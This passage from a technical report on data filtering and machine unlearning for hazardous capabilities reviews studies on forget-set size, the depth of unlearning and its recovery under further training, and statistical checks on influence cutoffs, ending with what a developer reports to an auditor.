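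This is the clearest case in which removing every explicit statement is not enough, but the conditions favoured the model. Every example was a hint about the same city, whereas hints about a hazard would be scattered through billions of unrelated tokens, and there would probably be too few for a model to pick up. The model also already knew about Paris and where it is, so it only had to connect that knowledge to a new label. Inventing a procedure that no document describes would be harder. The researchers also found this kind of inference unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

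Each hint's contribution may also be hard to detect with influence scores. One distance narrows the location to a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third may determine the location. With hundreds of distances available, each would then get a score close to zero, just as near-copies do. Grouping near-copies would not help, because every hint states a different distance.

### Removing the supporting documents too

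A developer who worries about indirect learning can move the cutoff further down the ranking or also filter neighbouring subjects. In a second experiment, on English Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of filtering more broadly. They trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens. A narrow filter removed only articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of all tokens. A broad filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and the earth and environment.

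The comparison uses the amount of computation an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text as well as the filtered model does. A lower figure means the filtered model is worse at predicting that kind of text.

| Measure | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent computation, biology | 5% | 4% |
| Equivalent computation, neighbouring subjects | 93% | 33% |
| Equivalent computation, general topics | 110% | 115% |
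| Biology text needed to relearn the subject by fine-tuning | 85 million tokens | 92 million tokens |

The broad filter badly harmed the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects and removed only a little more of their biology. It slowed the relearning of biology by only about 8%. Results on general topics improved because the researchers kept the amount of training fixed, so a larger share of the filtered models' training was on general text.

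Even the small gain in biology may not come from supporting documents. Each article had a single label, so an article on an infectious disease could be labeled medicine and still contain a lot of biology. The broad filter therefore removed some biology text that the narrow filter had missed.

In this experiment, stopping after the explicitly biological articles would have been reasonable. This is less clear for larger models, since indirectly related entries mattered more to the larger protein models. The Wikipedia experiment also measured only how well models predict encyclopaedia text, which may not reflect their ability to plan or correct a procedure.

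Anthropic thinks some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or methods like GRAM to separate them cleanly. For such a capability, a cutoff that catches every explicit document would leave much of the skill in place, and a lower cutoff would start to remove documents about ordinary chemistry and biology.

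## Can a small forget set suffice when a trained model is unlearned?

An unlearning method can in principle work from a sample of the relevant documents, whereas a filter has to catch nearly all of them. If the method's effect spreads from the examples in the forget set to similar text, the developer doesn't have to find every document behind a capability, however diffuse the influence is. This is the best argument against the view that diffuse influence requires an enormous forget set.

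Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, shows how the effect can spread. It runs training backwards on the forget set. One step on a listed document z, with step size η, changes the parameters by η∇L(z, θ). The loss on some unlisted text y then rises by approximately

η · ∇L(y, θ)ᵀ · ∇L(z, θ).

Gradient similarity scores influence with the same dot product. An unlearning step on one document therefore raises the loss on any text with a similar gradient, even if that text is not in the forget set.

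Suppose the gradient of each of a million relevant documents has a shared part and a private part of equal length, and the private parts point in unrelated directions. In the average gradient of 30 random documents, the shared part keeps its full length, while the private parts mostly cancel, leaving about 18% (1/√30) of their original length. Those 30 documents therefore push the model in almost the same direction as the whole million would. A tiny forget set can then counteract influence that is spread evenly across all the documents, but it can't remove what the model learns only from the private parts, such as a figure that appears in a single report.

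### Thirty articles instead of 600

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found something similar in practice. Researchers who use WMDP-Bio often unlearn only the first 600 articles of its forget corpus. Pal and colleagues compared unlearning all 600 with unlearning random subsets of them, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Their main method was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random vector while limiting changes to its activations on the retain set.

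| Articles used | Passes through them | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| 600 | 1 | 30.5% | 57.5% |
| 60, at random | 10 | 27.6% | 56.7% |
| 30, at random | 20 | 28.0% | 56.7% |

Guessing gives 25%, so 30 articles did at least as well as 600. Those 30 articles are about one in 800 of the documents in the full forget corpus. The researchers call this a coreset effect, after "coreset", the term for a small subset that can stand in for a whole dataset. They also found it in cybersecurity and in tests on news articles and the Harry Potter books.

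The smaller sets needed more passes, so the model processed about 600 articles' worth of text in each case. A developer using a smaller set therefore has fewer documents to find but needs about as much computation. With six articles, RMU needed more than 70 passes. NPO (negative preference optimisation), which makes the forget text less likely than it was under the original model, needed about 30 articles. Choosing the articles by gradient size, by cluster or by how well the model had memorised them was rarely much better than choosing at random.

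The effect may have more to do with vocabulary than with knowledge. Pal and colleagues had a language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity in the small subsets, and unlearning on those words alone produced most of the effect. In their printed examples, the unlearned models also continued ordinary passages about urinary infections and vaccines with gibberish. RMU may mainly have taught the model to produce gibberish when biomedical terms appear, and a few articles contain many such terms.

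The researchers suspect that the articles are also highly redundant, and that the effect would be much weaker if the examples were independent. A real hazard made up of dissimilar steps might therefore need a larger forget set than this benchmark does.

### Private data outside the list

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, measured the spread more directly by unlearning some private records and testing the others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on personal details, such as email addresses, from a public archive of Enron employees' messages. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct detail 14.5% of the time when asked directly. After gradient ascent or NPO on 5% of the records, it did so less than 1% of the time, both for those records and for the other 95%.

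Forgetting spread surprisingly far, given that one person's email address has no logical connection with another's. Gradient similarity explains much of the spread. The more closely an unlisted record's gradient matched the average gradient of the listed records, the more the model tended to forget it, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. How closely two people were connected in the email network predicted almost none of the spread.

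However, every question followed the same template, "Tell me the [PII type] of [PERSON]" (PII is personally identifiable information), so the direction the records share may reflect answering that kind of question more than the addresses themselves. If so, the model mostly learned to stop answering, and the addresses may still be in its parameters.

### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined a broad exclusion with a narrower forget set. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters from scratch. They used a classifier to rank the documents of an educational web corpus by medical content and excluded the highest-ranked documents, up to 20% of the corpus tokens, from ordinary training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one gradient-ascent step using only the documents in the top 5%.

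The 20% cutoff favours recall. On test documents, it flagged 99% of the medical ones, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were medical. The 5% cutoff favours precision, because a harmless document in the suppression set trains the model against harmless knowledge. It flagged only 51% of the medical documents, but 94% of the documents it flagged were medical.

The next table compares three versions of the 1.03-billion-parameter model with an unfiltered one. All three exclude the same 20%. The last column shows how much further training on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, it takes to return the model's loss on such papers to the unfiltered model's level.

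| Version | Added loss on PubMed | Added loss on medical answers | Added loss on biology answers | Added loss on general text | PubMed tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion only | 0.21 | 1.27 | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.10 million |
| Exclusion, then RMU | 4.05 | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 million |
| Exclusion with suppression | 8.04 | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 2.09 million |

The losses are in nats per token, so an increase of 4.09 makes each token of a correct medical answer about 60 times less likely on average, compared with 3.6 times for exclusion alone. The suppression set contained only web documents, with no PubMed papers or exam questions, so the effect extended beyond the listed documents. Suppression did much less damage to biology and almost none to general text.

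This result doesn't show that the 5% could replace the 20%. In a 113-million-parameter model, suppression slowed recovery even when medical documents stayed in the ordinary training data, but the model lost more general ability for the same resistance. Glarou and Jaggi think excluding those documents may matter more in larger models, which could have enough capacity to keep learning medicine despite the suppression steps. Even 5% of 20 billion tokens would be a billion tokens.

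### What a little further training brings back

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. In *PrivUn*, forgetting is shallow if the model fails a direct question but recovers after a little further training, and deep if it still fails afterwards. The table shows how often the Enron model gave the right private detail. Where there are two figures, the first is for listed records and the second for unlisted ones.

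| Model | Direct question | After a little further training |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Gradient ascent, 20% of records listed | 0.5% / 0.4% | 54.3% / 54.7% |
| Gradient ascent, 50% listed | 0.4% / 0.5% | 30.8% / 32.5% |
| NPO, 20% listed | 0.5% / 0.5% | 56.8% / 58.2% |
| NPO, 50% listed | 0.3% / 0.4% | 56.6% / 56.6% |
| RMU, 20% listed | 0% / 0% | 18.3% / 20.3% |
| Trained without the private records | 0.02% | 13.1% |

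Further training raises the success rate to 13% even in a model that never saw the private records, perhaps because it can guess some company addresses from a name. A deeply unlearned model should score close to that after the same training. With gradient ascent on a fifth of the records, the rate was still about 54%, barely below the original model's. When the forget set contained only 5% of the records, the rate was between 50% and 70%, although the model had seemed to forget nearly everything when questioned directly.

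The number of examples did matter for deep forgetting with gradient ascent, where listing half the records reduced recovery to about 31%. It made no difference with NPO. Chen and colleagues also selected records whose gradients best matched the forget set's average gradient. With gradient ascent, the best-matching 10% reduced recovery to 32%, about as much as a random 50% did. Careful selection can therefore make the set five times smaller, although 32% is still well above 13%.

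RMU came closest to deep forgetting, but the model's score on questions about retained news articles fell from 27 to 8. Changes in the model's internal activations suggest why the other methods are shallower. NPO left the activations almost unchanged until layer 24 of 28, so most of the processing that leads to an answer stayed the same. RMU changed the middle layers much more.

The medical experiment shows that the same forget set can suppress a capability much more durably when the developer uses it during pretraining than when they use it on the finished model. After RMU, medical loss was about as high as after suppression during pretraining, but recovery took 1.5 times as much training as after exclusion alone, compared with 20 times for suppression. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also ran gradient ascent on the finished model, using the same suppression set. Recovery then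 took 1.06 times as much training as after exclusion alone, compared with 13.5 times when they applied gradient ascent throughout pretraining.

Even the durable result has limits. The 2.09 million tokens needed for recovery are about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text.

On the biosecurity benchmark, Pal and colleagues found no sign that models unlearned with small forget sets were more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Such prompts raised accuracy to about 50% after unlearning on either 30 or 600 articles. But further training on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, sometimes restored the knowledge faster in models unlearned with the smaller sets. So one benefit of a larger forget set may be more durable unlearning, which the usual test scores don't measure.

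### Choosing supporting facts

A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still infer it from the fact that Arthur Weasley is their father. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested whether adding such supporting facts to the forget set helps. They used relationships from the Harry Potter books and two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

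For each target fact, the researchers searched the model's own knowledge for chains of facts that imply it. A chain fails if any one of its facts is missing, so the forget set doesn't need all of them. They chose the set of facts that broke every chain they had found while keeping the sum of the model's confidence in those facts as low as possible. For 100 targets in the 27-billion-parameter model, this gave a forget set of 236 facts, compared with 616 if it had included every supporting fact they found.

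They also expanded the target-only set to 236 examples to separate the effect of composition from the effect of size. The chain score below is 1 if unlearning broke every known chain and 0 if it weakened none on average. The last two columns show how many answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same after unlearning with each of the two 236-example sets.

| Method | Chain score, 100 targets | Chain score, targets only, 236 examples | Chain score, with supporting facts, 236 | Neighbours unchanged, targets only | Neighbours unchanged, with supporting facts |
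|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.871 | 0.926 | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| Gradient ascent and retain set | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.936 | 86.3% | 78.1% |
| NPO | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.926 | 87.0% | 77.7% |
| NPO and retain set | 0.555 | 0.716 | 0.883 | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.806 | 0.869 | 0.905 | 81.7% | 78.0% |

With all five methods, forget sets that included supporting facts scored better than target-only sets of the same size, so composition matters as well as count. Expanding the target-only set, which also meant more training steps, accounts for between a third and three-quarters of the total improvement, depending on the method. The score is also biased towards the supporting facts, because they belong to the chains it measures, and it doesn't test whether the model can still work out that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The supporting facts also did more damage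 to neighbouring knowledge in every case.

A larger unlearning set can also ruin the model. Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn the targets and all their supporting facts in the 31-billion-parameter model. The model got a perfect chain score, but it changed its answer to every neighbouring question and solved none of the reasoning tasks.

Unlearning became less effective as the number of targets grew. The average score in the 27-billion-parameter model was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The decline may be partly because the search found fewer of the chains behind the additional targets. A hazard with thousands of separate facts could be even harder to unlearn.

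### Which claims about size carry over?

Suppose a hazard consists of 1,000 facts, and 100 different documents state each one. A developer who excludes documents has to catch nearly all 100,000. For unlearning, a few examples per fact, or a few thousand in total, may be enough, since documents that state the same fact probably have similar gradients. If the facts also share a direction, as the Enron records seem to, the forget set could be smaller still. The size of a forget set, unlike that of an exclusion set, therefore depends more on how many different things the model has to forget than on how many documents teach them.

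The cutoffs on a share curve describe where the capability came from, so they are relevant to excluding data from training, but they are a poor guide to the size of an unlearning set. A cumulative-mass cutoff might select all 100 documents about one fact when three would be enough to unlearn it, and it can't select a useful example that was never in the training data.

The evidence that very small unlearning sets suffice comes mostly from asking direct questions of a model that nobody trains further. It doesn't support the same claim for a model with public weights, which others can train further. For such a model, the most durable result in these experiments combined a small suppression set with excluding a fifth of the corpus, so a developer might still have to remove a great deal of text because of diffuse influence.

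## How can a cutoff be chosen and checked?

A developer can use a share curve to choose a provisional cutoff for excluding documents from training. The developer then has to check how much influence remains below the cutoff, which random sampling can estimate, and whether a model trained without the documents above it still has the capability, which only retraining can show. Nobody appears to have published such a check for a whole hazardous capability, so the worked numbers below are invented.

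### Sampling below the cutoff

Suppose a corpus has 5 million documents, none with a negative score. The top 100,000 have a total influence mass of 900, and the lowest of them scores 0.002. The developer scores 10,000 documents drawn at random from the other 4.9 million and finds an average of 0.0003. The residual set therefore has an influence mass of about 4.9 million × 0.0003 = 1,470, or 62% of the corpus total of 2,370.

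Every score below the cutoff lies between 0 and 0.002, so no single document can distort the average much. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded numbers, turns this into a margin of error. With 95% confidence, the sample average is off by at most

R × √(ln(40) / (2n)),

where R is the range of possible scores and n is the sample size. Here that is 0.000027 per document, or 133 over 4.9 million documents. The residual mass is therefore between 1,337 and 1,603, or 60% to 64% of the total. Halving the margin would take a sample four times as large.

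A sample from the whole corpus has no such protection. Suppose the top 100 documents account for 200 of the 900, an average of 2 each. A sample of 10,000 includes one document in 500, so it misses all 100 about four times out of five. When it does, the estimated total is about 200 too low on average. If the sample includes one of them, that document typically adds about 1,000 to the estimate.

A larger sample reduces error only slowly when the tail is heavy enough for infinite variance, as some of the tails fitted by Grosse and colleagues seem to be. For a tail exponent a between 1 and 2, the error of a sample average shrinks roughly as n^(−(1−1/a)) instead of n^(−1/2). With a = 1.28, halving the error takes about 24 times as many documents instead of four times as many. A finite corpus always has a finite variance, but a sample much smaller than the corpus behaves much as if the variance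 were infinite. Taleb and Douady warn that the sampling bias described earlier can also make the distribution itself falsely appear to have changed, which could mislead a developer who scores more text each year.

If the developer has kept every document's score, they can add up the scores below the cutoff to get the residual mass with no sampling error. Sampling is useful when only the top of the ranking was saved, or when a fast method ranked the corpus and a better one is too slow to run on all of it. In the second case, the better method may score some documents below the cutoff above 0.002, so the margin of 133 no longer holds. Even if none of the 10,000 sampled documents scores that high, about 1,800 of the 4.9 million still could, with no upper limit on their scores.

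Negative scores complicate the estimate because the cutoff doesn't limit how low they can go. Setting them to zero keeps the margin at 133, but the estimate then includes the positive half of any noise. Keeping them requires a lower limit. If that limit is −0.002, the range doubles and the margin grows to 266. Suppose the positive scores contribute 0.0003 per document and the negative ones −0.00025. The net residual is then 245, with an interval from −21 to 511, so it could be zero even though the positive mass is 1,470. Both the net residual and the positive mass belong in the results, because some of the negative scores may be real.

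A second model, trained with a different random seed, can help separate influence from noise. The developer takes the sampled documents that scored above zero in the first model and averages their scores in the second, including negative scores. Noise that is independent between the two runs should average out to about zero, leaving the influence that persists across runs. The average can give a rough estimate for thousands of documents together, but it is little use for judging any one document because individual rankings are so unstable.

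### Counting relevant documents

Lawyers face a similar problem when they must hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read in full. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents and people read from the top until they decide to stop. They can then check a random sample of the unread documents to estimate elusion, the fraction of unread documents that are relevant (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021, *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*).

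An excluded set can hold many relevant documents even when a sample of it contains none. According to Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, if a sample of 1,600 excluded documents contains no relevant ones, then with 95% confidence at most 0.23% of all the excluded documents are relevant. In an excluded set of 4.9 million, that still allows about 11,000 relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack also warn that elusion, the share of excluded documents that are relevant, conveys no useful information on its own. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing has an elusion of only 1%. The average score below a cutoff can mislead in the same way. In the worked example, the average below the cutoff is a thirtieth of the average above it, yet the documents below hold more of the mass.

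Sample sizes copied from other fields can also mislead. Legal teams often sample about 2,400 documents because this gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points, a habit that *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation". In a corpus of 4.9 million documents, that margin equals 98,000 documents, which may be more than the total number of relevant ones.

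A developer can run an elusion test on the same documents used to estimate the residual mass. Readers would recognise a near-copy of a hazardous protocol even if its influence score is close to zero, and influence scores may reveal a supporting document that readers would consider harmless. Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing documents from both sides of the cutoff without telling readers which side each came from, since knowing would affect their judgement. Sampling both sides also matters for estimating recall. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out that an elusion sample alone can overestimate it.

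Lewis and colleagues also show how to set the cutoff by recall. The developer first finds a random sample of relevant documents, then moves the cutoff down the ranking until enough of them are above it. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, 14 of 14, 45 of 50, or 135 of 158 sampled documents must be above the cutoff. If 1% of the corpus is relevant, finding 50 relevant documents means labelling about 5,000 random ones. A larger sample is often worth the work, because the developer can usually stop higher in the ranking and remove fewer harmless documents.

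Repeating a test until it succeeds makes the result unreliable. Suppose 0.1% of the residual set is relevant, or 4,900 documents. A sample of 1,600 then has about a one in five chance of containing none of them. A developer who lowers the cutoff slightly after each failure and draws a new sample has about a two in three chance of getting a sample with no relevant documents within five attempts, even if the residual set hardly changes. Lewis and colleagues call this sequential bias, and it also arises when someone uses the same sample to choose the stopping point and report the result. The developer can avoid this bias by using one sample to choose the cutoff, then fixing the cutoff and reporting the result from a fresh sample drawn once.

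### Fitting the tail

Fitting a power law to the highest scores can indicate how high the scores in unscanned text might go. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a widely used procedure. It chooses the starting point x_min that makes the fitted law and the data above it as similar as possible, and estimates the tail exponent from the n scores above that point:

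a = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min).

The next step is to simulate datasets from the fitted law and check whether the real data lie unusually far from it. The last step is to compare the power law with alternatives such as a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve.

Clauset and colleagues show that samples of 100 from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution can all look roughly straight on logarithmic axes, so a straight line is not enough to identify a power law. Fitting a line to a histogram can also give a badly wrong exponent. In their tests, it gave values between 1.2 and 1.5 when the true density exponent was 2.5. They recommend about 1,000 observations in the tail for locating x_min. *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* (Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2012) cites evidence that the procedure can reject data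 simulated from a true power law, so a rejection isn't conclusive.

Grosse and colleagues compared the power law with six other distributions for their top 500 scores, but not with the log-normal. The omission matters if anyone uses the fit to estimate the mass at lower scores. To see how much, suppose the top 100,000 documents in the worked example follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.29, which matches their mass of 900 and the cutoff score of 0.002. The table compares three ways of estimating the mass below the cutoff.

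| Method | Estimated residual mass |
|---|---|
| Power law fitted to the top 500 | 1,250 (710 to 2,000) |
| Log-normal fitted to the top 500 | 80 |
| Random sample of 10,000 below the cutoff | 1,470 (1,337 to 1,603) |

The range in the first row reflects only the uncertainty in estimating the exponent from 500 scores, and is valid only if the power law holds for the whole corpus. The log-normal estimate is about sixteen times lower, but the two cumulative curves differ by only about one percentage point over the top 500 scores, which is too little to tell which fits better. Clauset and colleagues warn that distributions which fit the observed data equally well can give enormously different results when extrapolated. Their warning concerned extrapolation to even rarer events, whereas here the extrapolation is to the lower scores of the remaining 99.99% of documents.

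Scores from further down the ranking would show which curve is wrong. The log-normal predicts a mass of about 600 for the top 100,000 documents, well below 900. Neither fit can replace a sample from below the cutoff, because the sample does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

### Retraining on nested removals

The developer could test how the capability changes by training small models from scratch without the top 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% of documents. Each set contains the one before. For each set, a control removes random documents with the same total number of tokens. In every case, the developer replaces the removed text to keep the amount of training the same. With five seeds for each set and each control, the experiment takes 50 runs, plus five on the full corpus. The protein experiment came close to this design with its nested tiers, but it did not repeat runs with different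 seeds.

The ranking should come from different training runs than the ones used in the test. Otherwise, a ranking valid only for the run that produced it could look better than it is. As a second control, the developer could remove random documents on the same subject. If these removals work just as well, a topic classifier is enough without influence scores.

The developer then plots the capability against the number of documents removed, with one line for the ranked sets and one for the random sets. If the ranked line falls to chance at 1% and stays there, removing 1% is enough for those models and tests, even if the residual set has a large estimated mass. If the line is still falling at 10%, the documents between 1% and 10% had real influence. If extending the ranked removal lowers the capability no more than extending the random removal, the additional documents matter no more than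 random ones, and lowering the cutoff to include them achieves nothing. This is true whether the influence measured in that part of the ranking is noise or is spread evenly over the corpus.

Redundancy is an exception, because the ranked line can stay flat while many copies of a fact remain, then drop when the last few are removed. The experiment should therefore include one very large removal, such as everything a broad topic filter flags.

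Small differences between the lines may be due to random variation. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between seeds, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so a real difference of less than 2 points could easily be missed. Sequential bias can also recur, because a developer who picks the smallest set that brings accuracy down to chance level will tend to pick one whose score was low partly by luck. Testing the chosen set again with new seeds and unused test questions gives a fairer result.

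### From small models to large ones

Small models used in place of large ones, known as proxy models, have often predicted results at larger scale. But *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that experiments with proxy models alone can't establish whether a result carries over, so researchers have to check it with larger models. The paper also cites evidence that proxy models stop being a valid guide to data selection when other training settings change. A developer should therefore keep the learning-rate schedule and the amount of training text per parameter as close as possible to those planned for the large model, or scale them with model size by the same rule.

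A forget set that is adequate for a small model may be too small for a large one, as the protein experiment suggested. Running the nested design at several model sizes would show whether the smallest adequate set grows. If that set is 1% of documents at 100 million parameters, 1.5% at 300 million and 2.2% at 1 billion, the trend suggests about 3.3% at 3 billion. The developer can test this prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model without that 3.3%. Even if the prediction is correct, it would be weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger, which the developer still has to test directly.

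### What to report to an auditor

An auditor can't judge a cutoff from the number of removed documents alone. The developer's report should state:

- What fraction of the corpus the developer scored, and how they chose it. Li and colleagues scored up to 3.8 million examples, which would be less than 1% of a corpus of 500 million documents. A random scan can estimate the share curve, but it doesn't find the documents to remove. If 2% of a scan of 5 million score above the cutoff, the other 495 million contain nearly 10 million more that nobody has identified.
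- Which model and scoring method produced the ranking, and how well the scores predicted retraining. One common measure is the linear datamodeling score, which expresses the result of the random-subset check described earlier as a rank correlation.
- How the developer combined scores across test questions, including any normalisation.
- Which cutoff rule the developer used, how many documents and tokens it removed, and whether they fixed it before drawing the final sample.
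- The estimated residual mass, with the sample size, the margin of error and the treatment of negative scores. In the worked example, the forget set holds 38% of the positive influence mass, with a range of 36% to 40%. The number of relevant documents found in the sample belongs here too.
- The capability measured after removal, in more than one question format and after some further training, alongside results for the unfiltered and random-removal models. The report should give the number of seeds and the model sizes, and any loss of ordinary abilities.

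An auditor with access to the corpus and the scoring software could repeat the sampling by drawing another 10,000 documents. Retraining would take far more compute, so the auditor may have to rely on the developer's trained models and test them independently.
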